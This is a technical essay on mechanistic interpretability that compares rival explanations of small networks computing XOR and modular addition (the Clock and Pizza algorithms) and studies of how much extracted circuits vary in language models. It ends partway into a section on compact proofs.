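XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden ReLU neurons can compute it:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above ½, and 0 if it is not.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

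One candidate algorithm uses logic gates. It computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. To compare it with the network, we match h₁ to "or" and h₂ to "and", and count any positive value as true. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we transfer the value of "and" from the source to the base. In the algorithm, "or" stays true and "and" becomes true, so the output changes from 1 to 0. In the network, h₂ rises from 0 to 1 and h₁ − 2h₂ falls from 1 to −1, which also counts as 0. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 pairs of base and source, whichever gate's value is transferred.

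The other candidate is the intended algorithm, which computes s = a + b and takes the remainder on division by 2. In this alignment the two neurons together represent s, and their values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) stand for 0, 1 and 2. Copying both neurons' values from a run on the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) makes the network answer 0. The algorithm also answers 0 when s is set to 2. The network and the algorithm again match on all 16 pairs, so this alignment is also perfect.

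The test does reject some alignments. Although h₁ equals a + b on every input, it cannot stand for s alone. Moving h₁ = 2 into a run on (0, 0) gives the answer 1, but the algorithm gives 0.

Still, the intended algorithm passes the interchange test rather easily. Overwriting the whole hidden layer makes the network solve the source problem instead of the base problem, as an algorithm with a single intermediate value would if that value were overwritten. The argument works for any modulus if the network is always right, the hidden layer is the only route to the output, and pairs with different ordinary sums produce different hidden-layer states. A network that met these conditions at p = 59 would pass as an implementation of adding and taking the remainder, even if every neuron in it belonged to a Clock. The test adds nothing to the case against that description, which rests on what the individual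 neurons compute.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 made no errors. For each one, they divided every neuron's activations into zeros and ones and looked for logic gates that matched them. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total. For the search that starts with an algorithm, they tested two candidate formulas for XOR, and both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 ways altogether.

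Another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have several readings. They list 24 for a circuit whose second hidden layer has two active neurons, here called P and Q. The cut-off values in the list imply these activations:

| a, b | Neuron P | Neuron Q | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | 0 |

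On one reading, P counts as 1 when its value exceeds 0.151, which happens when the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses P and ignores Q. On another, Q counts as 1 when its value exceeds 0.987, which happens when the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies Q and ignores P. Both readings fit every normal run of the network, but the answer comes from P in the first and from Q in the second.

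As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search in these runs skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

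Incomplete training explains little of this, since training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that aligned. Training one network on several Boolean functions at once had a larger effect, and the number of explanations fell until there were about four functions. That is some reason to expect fewer rival explanations in networks that have to do more with the same neurons. A network for modular addition has thousands of pairs to get right instead of four, but it also has hundreds of neurons instead of six, and these experiments do not show which difference would have the larger effect.

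Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone, which had seven neurons and took input from three others, contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, so researchers use search algorithms, which often return different circuits for the same task. Two studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about what these differences mean.

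In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the words in the prompts were. Their main task was copying. After A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, the model should continue with D. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections between a model's components and removes those with little effect on its output. They ran it three times for each combination of five Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights) and five sets of prompts (four bands of word frequency and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits.

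The circuits looked different, with two circuits from the same model sharing on average between 37% and 80% of the connections that either contained. The overlap was slightly higher within a frequency band than between bands. But the differences seemed to have little to do with word frequency. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that ACDC had found for only one band to the core shared by all circuits, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81 to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchanges in the full models gave a similar result. The four larger models followed the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

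A null result like this is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first symbol of the prompt determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these networks, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests that had given the null result found clearly different circuits in these networks, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The comparison across word frequencies also held up on a second task, subject-verb agreement, although with fewer kinds of test.

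The circuits were imperfect substitutes for each other. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while those found with common words were right on 71.7% of prompts with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The imbalance mostly reversed on the second task.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the model and the task the same and varied the analysis. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with the right name. He crossed seven choices that an analyst has to make:

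- the objective of the search
- the method of ablation
- the altered prompts used for comparison
- the measure of success
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed

Every option came from published software. One search objective crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

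Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale also compared how the circuits behaved. Pairs were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. He takes this as a direct answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, because if the search were just picking among interchangeable circuits, those circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples.

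### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method with one setting per model, so they looked for all their circuits by nearly the same standard. Changing the ablation method or the measure of success, as Mahale did, changes what counts as a good circuit, so his result covers variation that the Pythia study hardly tested. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

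Circuit size probably matters even more. A third of Mahale's circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, while others had 10,000. When he compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of conflicting statements fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. The rate for random circuits of equal size was 42.3%, so the search did better than chance. Accuracy varied with size, from 51% to 95%, and a circuit that fails on half the examples explains little of the model's behaviour. In the Pythia study, by contrast, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

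The two studies' figures for how often circuits agree on single examples conflict less than they appear to. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. These circuits were right about 88 to 96% of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79 to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Mahale's most accurate circuits agreed on about 92%, also close to what unrelated errors would produce. In both studies, such agreement is weak evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. The transfer and interchange tests provide stronger evidence for the Pythia models, and Mahale reports nothing comparable.

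I think the Pythia models use much the same mechanism for rare and common words, but analysts using different settings can still reach contradictory conclusions about one model. It would be fairer to apply the transfer and interchange tests to circuits of equal size and accuracy found with different settings. Mahale's paper is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and its planned replication on a Pythia model had not been run when the preprint appeared. Both papers agree that a single extracted circuit is not enough to identify a mechanism.

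### Would stricter criteria leave one explanation?

One response is to set stricter standards for explanations. In the Boolean experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Further interventions would narrow the candidates more in some cases. In the network with neurons P and Q, for example, one could set P to its value for equal inputs during a run on unequal ones. If the output neuron reverses P and ignores Q, the answer should change, and if it copies Q, the answer should stay the same. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's states and include a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

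Interventions also need limits, because their results depend on how freely one may translate between network and algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls such a translation an abstraction map. A complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that if any map is allowed, then under minimal conditions every network implements every algorithm.

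Researchers therefore often allow only simple translations, such as rotations or other linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this does not remove the problem. They imagine a language model with one extra neuron, which registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Interchanges along the combined direction then make gender appear to determine the verb. They also found such false features in real models, including on two-digit addition. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

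*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that combines five dimensions of evaluation. An even stricter test would be to use the explanation to prove the network's accuracy.

Some stricter criteria already exist for modular addition. The Boolean experiments reduce every activation to 0 or 1, which discards most of the numerical information, whereas the Clock and Pizza formulas predict the size of every logit. Zhong and colleagues used those predictions to distinguish Clock from Pizza in Model A, which they could not have done by counting correct answers. But a good fit does not show which neurons compute the absolute values, and in group arithmetic, researchers have published rival accounts of the same trained networks. Better measurements can therefore rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one.

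### Does an explanation have to be unique?

An explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but lead to identical predictions. If two accounts of a network are equally useful for predicting its behaviour and for changing it, it may not matter which one a researcher uses.

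This defence works only where the rival explanations make the same predictions about what matters. The two readings of P and Q make the same predictions for every normal run, but they have opposite implications for someone who wants to change the answer by adjusting P. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza give the same answer to 46 + 20, but they differ in how easily a small disturbance would make that answer wrong.

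### When rival explanations are the same algorithm

Some of the algorithms that fit the evidence are one algorithm counted several times. In the XOR network with neurons P and Q, four of the 56 possible formulas aligned. The first outputs 1 if "a and b" is false and "a or b" is true. The second outputs 1 unless "a and b" is true or "a or b" is false. The two conditions are equivalent, and the formulas use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are also rewordings of each other and only add a redundant check to the first pair, so the four do not seem to be different algorithms. The conflict over P and Q is more serious, because it concerns which neuron the output depends on.

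The two algorithms for the hand-built XOR network can be reconciled too. "Or" and "and" together record how many inputs are 1. Neither is true when no input is 1, only "or" is true when one input is, and both are true when two are. Computing the gates is a way to count, so the two accounts describe one procedure at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses this idea when it defines an implementation as a set of circuits that share an interpretation. McCracken and colleagues similarly treat Clocks and Pizzas as two ways to carry out one template.

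At larger moduli, the intended algorithm is harder to reconcile with the Clock. With p = 59, the intended algorithm has to treat sums of 11 and 70 differently, even though they are equal modulo 59, whereas the Clock never has to distinguish between them. Both methods compute addition modulo 59, but so does a memorised table, so computing the same function does not make them the same algorithm.

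## Do attention networks add angles before the hidden layer?

Researchers who think networks learn several algorithms and those who think networks share one disagree about a factual question, namely whether attention adds the angles before the hidden layer. Zhong and colleagues hold that ordinary attention can multiply the two embeddings, so that the hidden layer would receive a point already at the summed angle w(a+b). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that such a Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, attention mostly averages the two points, as in the Pizza, and Model B is no longer an example of a second algorithm.

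Nanda and colleagues claimed only that the attention and hidden layers together compute the angle sum. In their main network, just two of the five key frequencies had clear products in the attention heads. The objection therefore applies mainly to the stricter Clock, in which attention alone computes the sum.

### How attention could add angles

The formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their attention heads shows how this could work. Suppose a head gives a the weight ½ + r(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), gives b the rest, and passes on sin(wx) for each number x. Its output is

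½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + r(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the second part gives

(r/2)(sin(2wa) + sin(2wb)) − r·sin(w(a+b))

The last term is the sine of the summed angle, with a minus sign that later weights can reverse. So this head adds the two angles before the hidden layer, but only weakly. An attention weight must be between 0 and 1, so r can be at most ¼. Even at r = ¼, the summed angle accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the head's output. Most of the rest comes from ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)), which is one coordinate of the Pizza algorithm's midpoint.

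Two heads can do better than one if the second reverses both its wave and its output. The averages then cancel and the products add, so the summed angle accounts for two thirds of the variance. A transformer with four heads can therefore get much closer to a Clock, if training leads the heads to combine in this way.

### The disc and the torus

The main theorem of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concerns simple neurons, whose preactivation is one wave in a plus one wave in b. With phases φ and θ, the angle-sum identity gives

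cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + θ) = cos φ·cos(wa) − sin φ·sin(wa) + cos θ·cos(wb) − sin θ·sin(wb)

Now put the preactivations of all neurons with one frequency into a table X, with a row for each of the p² pairs and a column for each neuron. The identity splits X into a product of two smaller tables, X = VW, where V describes the pairs and W the neurons. When the phases for a and b are independent, the row of V for the pair (a, b) is

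(cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb))

and the column of W for a neuron is (cos φ, −sin φ, cos θ, −sin θ). Four numbers per pair are enough to reproduce every neuron, however many there are, so X has rank 4. The points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because a and b each move around their own circle.

If φ = θ in every neuron, the terms in a and b combine. The row of V shrinks to

(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

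and the column of W to (cos φ, −sin φ). Now X has rank 2, and the points fill a disc. Each one is twice the midpoint that the Pizza uses.

The disc is a projection of the torus, because adding the first coordinate of a point on the torus to the third, and the second to the fourth, gives the corresponding point on the disc. For 20 and 50 at frequency 17, again with p = 59, the point on the torus is (0.080, −0.997, −0.833, 0.553) and the point on the disc is (−0.753, −0.444). The projection loses some information. The pairs (20, 50) and (50, 20) map to the same point on the disc, but this doesn't matter because they have the same answer. The Pizza's difficulty with pairs on opposite sides of the circle also appears here, since the point for 46 and 20 is (0.053, 0.003), almost at the centre of the disc.

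Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks compute the same map from the torus to a circle, given by the angle-sum identities. Networks that concatenate the embeddings map the torus to the circle directly, while the others pass through the disc first. On this account, the hidden layer performs the multiplication, with ReLU as the non-linear step.

The theorem excludes the Clock only because it assumes simple neurons, which don't receive the products, such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), that the summed angle requires. The algebra holds for any phases, and the assumptions about how the phases are distributed are used to show that the rank is no lower than stated. Whether real networks run the Clock therefore depends on how well the simple-neuron formula describes what their hidden layers receive.

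The two cases are also less separate than the theorem makes them look, because it counts even a tiny difference between φ and θ as the torus case. For neurons of equal strength, the share of variance outside the disc's two dimensions is the average of sin²((φ−θ)/2). This share is 0 when the phases are equal and rises smoothly to ½ when they are independent. Measurements are needed to establish where trained networks lie between these values.

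### What the released Clock model contains

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, Models A and B according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. For one frequency in each network, they gathered the preactivations of all its neurons and computed their principal components. They did the same for two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that concatenates them.

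In the concatenating network, each of the first four components explained about 25% of the variance, as the theorem predicts for a torus. In the other three networks, the first two components explained more than 99%, and a plot of them showed a disc, whereas a Clock would have produced a circle with an empty middle. Model B looked almost identical to Model A.

This is the most direct evidence against the Clock, and it comes from the network that Zhong and colleagues used as their example of a Clock. Two dimensions hold over 99% of the variance, so the phases for a and b typically differ by less than about 11.5°, which is under two places on a circle of 59 numbers. Any sizeable term in a + b would normally have appeared as further components. However, the published plot covers only one of Model B's frequencies, and the attention heads that Nanda and colleagues studied treated different frequencies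 differently.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also summed the post-ReLU outputs of the neurons in each group. In Models A and B and in the network that adds embeddings, the total fell as a and b got further apart. They infer that the logits depend on a − b in all three networks, although Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza algorithm.

That inference is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements of Model B. Its correct logits depended only weakly on a − b, and its gradient symmetricity was far below the 100% it would have if the hidden layer received only the sum of the two embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also acknowledge that the network never computes an unweighted sum of neuron outputs, and the output weights could change the pattern. Either Model B's other frequencies behave differently or a small part of the hidden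 layer's input has a large effect on its logits.

### Phases across hundreds of networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks with one hidden layer at p = 59. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly, and they call the distribution of these pairs a phase alignment distribution. In a simple neuron, the pair reveals the two phases and lies on the line a = b when the phases are equal. As a check, they also recorded the centre of mass of each neuron's activity.

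The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many networks this involved. The main text gives 703 networks across four designs, but two appendices give 703 of each design, or 2,812 in total. The larger number seems more likely because the appendices are more specific.

Networks that add the embeddings had all their neurons on the line a = b, while those that concatenate them had neurons spread widely over the table. In both types of attention network, the neurons were scattered modestly on either side of the line, slightly more with ordinary attention than with constant attention.

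The skip connection, a path that carries information around the attention layer, probably explains why even constant attention produces some spread. Zhong and colleagues read the answer at the position of the second number, where this path adds the embedding of b once more. If M stands for the combined attention matrices, the hidden layer receives

M(E(a) + E(b)) + E(b)

The two embeddings therefore pass through different weights, and the phases can differ without any multiplication. Nanda and colleagues placed an equals sign after the two numbers and read the answer at that position, so their network lacks this asymmetry.

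Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.38 in their results. The distance between constant and ordinary attention is small, but the paper reports different values for it. The caption under the plots gives 0.0237 for the strongest activations and 0.0181 for the centres of mass, while the appendix table for the same plots gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. Another appendix table compares only how far the neurons lie from the line a = b and gives 0.0705 and 0.0520. By the same measures, the distance between concatenating networks and either attention type is at least five times as large.

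A full Clock would probably have been visible in these distributions. A neuron that received only cos(w(a+b)) would respond equally to every pair with the same sum, so its strongest response could fall far from the line a = b. Small terms in a + b might not have been visible, because the method reduces each neuron to two phases by assuming that it is simple, and so cannot test that assumption very well.

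### Counting holes

A further test uses topology, the study of features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated them for the 3,481 points that each group of neurons produces. They used persistent homology, which links points at increasing distances and identifies the holes that last over a wide range of distances.

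They trained 100 networks of each design with one, two and three hidden layers. In the first layer, networks that concatenate the embeddings produced a torus, while the other three designs mostly produced a disc. From the second layer onwards, the attention networks and those that add the embeddings had either a disc or a circle, while the concatenating networks changed from a torus to a circle without forming a disc. Constant and ordinary attention gave nearly the same results, although fewer discs remained in later layers with ordinary attention.

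This test can detect the disputed terms only if they are large enough. On a pure disc, all pairs on opposite sides of the circle meet at the centre. Adding cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) as extra coordinates would spread those pairs into a ring, opening a hole and giving the shape the Betti numbers of a circle. The ring's radius equals the size of the added terms, so small terms make a small hole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that their method has trouble detecting small holes. It sometimes found a disc in the logits, but in every such case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

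The predominance of discs in the first layer is therefore good evidence that attention rarely does most of the multiplying, though attention could still do some of it.

### How well simple neurons describe the hidden layer

Nanda and colleagues' neuron fits don't show whether products of a wave in a and a wave in b arose before ReLU or in it. They fitted degree-2 formulas containing such products to 433 of their 512 hidden neurons, but they fitted activations, which come after ReLU, and ReLU creates products by itself. For a simple neuron with no constant offset, single waves and products of two waves explain at least 96% of the variance in its activation, so simple neurons would easily have passed Nanda and colleagues' 85% threshold. The fits therefore don't contradict the simple-neuron model, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present their own fits as a contrast to them in *Unifying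 Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*.

The replacement experiments of McCracken and colleagues give more direct evidence. When they replaced a transformer's first-layer preactivations with single waves, accuracy stayed at 100% in most training settings. It would have fallen if the network had relied on summed angles from its attention layer. But accuracy depends only on which candidate answer scores highest, so the experiments show that the network can do without summed-angle terms, but they don't show how much those terms add to the correct answer's lead over the others.

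Attention in these networks does add some angles before the hidden layer. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention combine the usual two waves with a wave in a + b of the same frequency. These neurons cause faint patches away from the line a = b in the plots of total activity, and the patches appear only with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak non-linear layer, too weak to give every neuron such a term, and add that the simple-neuron model still fits best in the first layer across the settings that McCracken and colleagues tested. This agrees with the calculation for a single head above.

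Even small terms of this kind can matter for the logits. Consider an idealised group of neurons with equal phases φ, spread evenly around the circle. Besides its two single waves, each neuron receives ε·cos(w(a+b) + 2φ), where ε is small, and passes its output to candidate c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). The average contribution per neuron is approximately

(0.212·|cos(w(a−b)/2)| + 0.25·ε)·cos(w(a+b−c))

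The first part is the Pizza's score and the second is the Clock's. The Clock's part is surprisingly large because the linear half of ReLU passes the summed angle through, whereas the Pizza's part has to come from the other half. If the extra term makes up 1% of the variance in the preactivations, ε is 0.14 and the Clock's part is about a quarter of the Pizza's average size. For 46 + 20 at frequency 17, where the Pizza contributes almost nothing, the Clock's part would be about six times as large as the Pizza's.

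So a first layer that is more than 99% disc can still produce logits with a noticeable Clock component. This doesn't fully explain Model B, because adding a constant to every correct logit doesn't remove the variation with a − b. It does show that the share of variance in the first layer is a poor guide to what determines the margin on difficult pairs.

### The two older measures, tested again

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared the designs by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The table lists the distances from the appendices. The two columns on phases use the strongest activations.

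| Designs compared | Phases | Distance from the line a = b | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.0338 | 0.0705 | 0.7750 | 0.2078 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.0968 | 0.3032 | 1.2725 | 0.7534 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.1239 | 0.3888 | 0.9688 | 0.7079 |
| Concatenating and constant attention | 0.1987 | 0.6323 | 1.3503 | 1.2255 |
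| Concatenating and ordinary attention | 0.1723 | 0.5695 | 1.2360 | 1.0990 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.2889 | 0.9508 | 1.3471 | 1.2488 |

The two attention types are the closest pair in every column of the paper's table. But their distance for gradient symmetricity is 0.775, which is labelled a "very strong difference" in the same table. The paper still calls the distance between them small and concludes that they are very close under all metrics. That conclusion fits the phases and, less well, distance irrelevance, but not gradient symmetricity.

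The same appendix concludes that both attention types are far from plain addition of the embeddings, but the main text groups all three designs as nearly the same. The topology supports the grouping because all three mostly form discs, while the distances support the appendix's conclusion.

The explanation that both measures detect only differing phases works well for networks without attention, where nothing else distinguishes adding from concatenating. With ordinary attention, a small change to the embedding of a also changes the attention weights, so the gradient depends on the mechanism that could multiply the embeddings. When the phases barely differ but the gradients differ a lot, this suggests that attention affects the logits in a way the phases do not capture.

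The overlap between the values for constant and ordinary attention isn't a strong objection either. Zhong and colleagues designed the measures to identify algorithms, and they also found a Pizza in a network with ordinary attention. If some networks with ordinary attention run Pizzas and others run hybrids, the values for the two designs should overlap even with perfect measures.

### Differences in training

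The later networks also differed from those of 2023 in how they learned:

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues | Later networks, ordinary attention | Later networks, constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the table used for training | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs per step | All training pairs | 59 | 59 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.00025 |
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |

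The weight decay values are on different scales because AdamW shrinks the weights directly, here by 0.2% per step, whereas the later networks used a penalty whose effect Adam rescales. Still, there is no reason to think the two setups have the same effect. Within the later study, the two attention types also had different learning rates and a 25-fold difference in weight decay. The distances between the attention types therefore reflect training settings as well as attention, and could be larger or smaller than the effect of attention alone.

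Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that first-layer neurons are simple whatever the settings, citing the wide range that McCracken and colleagues tested. That range suggests that small changes don't matter, but it covers only the same form of weight decay, at values up to 0.001. The better answer to this objection is that Model B, which Zhong and colleagues trained, still shows a disc, at least at one frequency.

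On present evidence, the hidden layer probably does most of the multiplying in networks with one layer of ordinary attention, and the strict Clock is uncommon if it occurs at all. The evidence that attention contributes nothing is much weaker. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations* is more moderate than the later paper and describes both attention types as mixtures, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

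### A measurement that could decide the question

An experiment could settle the disagreement by measuring how much of the first layer's variance lies in cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) as the attention rate rises from 0 to 1. The networks should use the original settings of Zhong and colleagues, since the claimed transition from Pizza to Clock occurred under them.

One would record each neuron's preactivation for all 3,481 pairs and apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Waves in a alone, in b alone, in a + b and in a − b are uncorrelated over the full table, so each accounts for a separate share of the variance, and the shares can be added. The share in a + b cannot exceed what the existing single-wave fits leave unexplained. But those fits cover only attention rates of 0 and 1, and McCracken and colleagues trained the networks for them with the newer settings.

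If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the share should stay close to zero at every attention rate. If attention switches the network to another algorithm, the share should rise at about the rate where distance irrelevance passes 0.6, the cut-off that Zhong and colleagues used. Because small terms can have large effects, one should also remove the waves in a + b from the preactivations and measure the logits again. If the logits then depend strongly on a − b, as a Pizza's do, the network resembled a Clock because its attention layer had added the angles.

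## Must an explanation cover the hidden layer?

If attention leaves most of the multiplying to the hidden layer, an explanation of these networks has to deal with that layer. Zhong and colleagues checked what it computes for one circle in a network without attention. They wrote out the weights of the circle's 44 hidden units, fed in points (cos t, sin t) from all round the circle, and got a curve very close to 8·cos(2t + 2). The output completes two cycles each time the input goes round once, so the units double the angle. The check confirms what the 44 units compute, but it doesn't explain why those particular weights compute it.

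Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, object that this leaves the hidden layer a black box. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and derived the doubling from a pattern in the weights. They argue that each neuron samples a function at one phase, and that the sum over neurons approximates the function's integral.

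### How ReLU neurons double an angle

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in most neurons' preactivations. With constant attention, a and b pass through the same weights, so a neuron with phase φ receives, up to scale,

½(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) = cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(u + φ), where u = w(a+b)/2

The neuron applies ReLU and passes the result to candidate c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, as He and colleagues also found.

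Leave out the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) for now. If a group has many neurons whose phases cover the circle, their sum approaches an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(u + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ

To evaluate it, let θ = u + φ. The output weight becomes cos(2θ − (2u − wc)), and ReLU keeps only the part from θ = −π/2 to θ = π/2. The angle-sum identity then splits the integral into two, both over that range:

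cos(2u − wc)·∫ cos θ·cos 2θ dθ + sin(2u − wc)·∫ cos θ·sin 2θ dθ

The integral with sin 2θ is zero, because its values at θ and −θ cancel. In the other, cos θ·cos 2θ equals ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), which integrates to ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔. The result is

(2/3)·cos(2u − wc) = (2/3)·cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score, although no neuron received a product of a wave in a and a wave in b.

We can now restore the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). If it is positive, it passes through ReLU unchanged and multiplies the result. If it is negative, ReLU keeps the opposite half of the wave, which has the same effect as shifting every phase by half a turn. The output weight depends on 2φ, which shifts by a whole turn, so the weight stays the same. The integral doesn't change either, because it covers the full circle. Only the size of the factor matters, which explains the absolute value in the Pizza's formula, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)).

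### A sum with five neurons

A few neurons come close to the integral. For 20 + 50 = 11 modulo 59 at frequency 17, u is 30.5° and the number 11 is at 61.0°. The table gives each neuron's contribution to candidate 11 for five evenly spaced phases, with a factor of +1 and with a factor of −1.

| Phase φ | cos(u + φ) | Output weight for 11 | Contribution, factor +1 | Contribution, factor −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
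| 0° | 0.862 | 0.485 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 72° | −0.217 | −0.906 | 0 | −0.196 |
| 144° | −0.995 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.977 |
| 216° | −0.399 | −0.682 | 0 | −0.272 |
| 288° | 0.749 | 0.122 | 0.092 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.509 | 0.509 |

Different neurons are active in the two cases, but the totals agree. Multiplying either total by the spacing between phases, 2π/5, gives 0.640, which is 4% below the exact value of 0.667. For 20 + 50 the factor is −0.437, so the score is 0.437 × 0.640, or 0.280. As the candidate varies, the five-neuron score peaks at 59.9° instead of 61.0°, which is close enough for 11 to score highest.

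For other sums, the correct answer's score is between about 6% too low and 11% too high. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of phases, and with nine phases it is at most about 3%. Zhong and colleagues' recipe with four absolute values is the same sum with eight phases. Its errors are larger than with five phases, up to 18%, because its phases form opposite pairs and both phases in a pair sample the same absolute value.

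### How well trained networks approximate the integral

The phases in trained networks are not evenly spaced. At frequency 12 in the main network, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and had a standard deviation of 0.049 radians. Gaps between independent random phases would be only slightly more uneven.

Still, the sum is much closer to the integral than it would be if the phases were random. Yip and colleagues compared the two for every input and found an error of 5% of the integral's average size. A group of 116 neurons with random phases and equal weights would typically be off by about 30%, and one with perfectly even phases by about 0.1%.

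A measurement by He and colleagues suggests how uneven phases can work this well. In their ReLU network, the neurons of one frequency had phases for which the averages of cos(nφ) and sin(nφ) were close to zero for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The linear half of ReLU, x/2, adds unwanted terms that vanish when the averages for n = 1 and n = 3 do, and the largest errors in the absolute-value half, |x|/2, depend on the averages for n = 2 and n = 4. So training doesn't have to space the phases evenly, as long as these averages are close to zero. Wang and colleagues proved that random phases also suffice if the layer is wide enough.

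### Compact proofs

Yip and colleagues wanted to test their account without trying every input. They took the idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turned explanations of networks into proofs about their accuracy.

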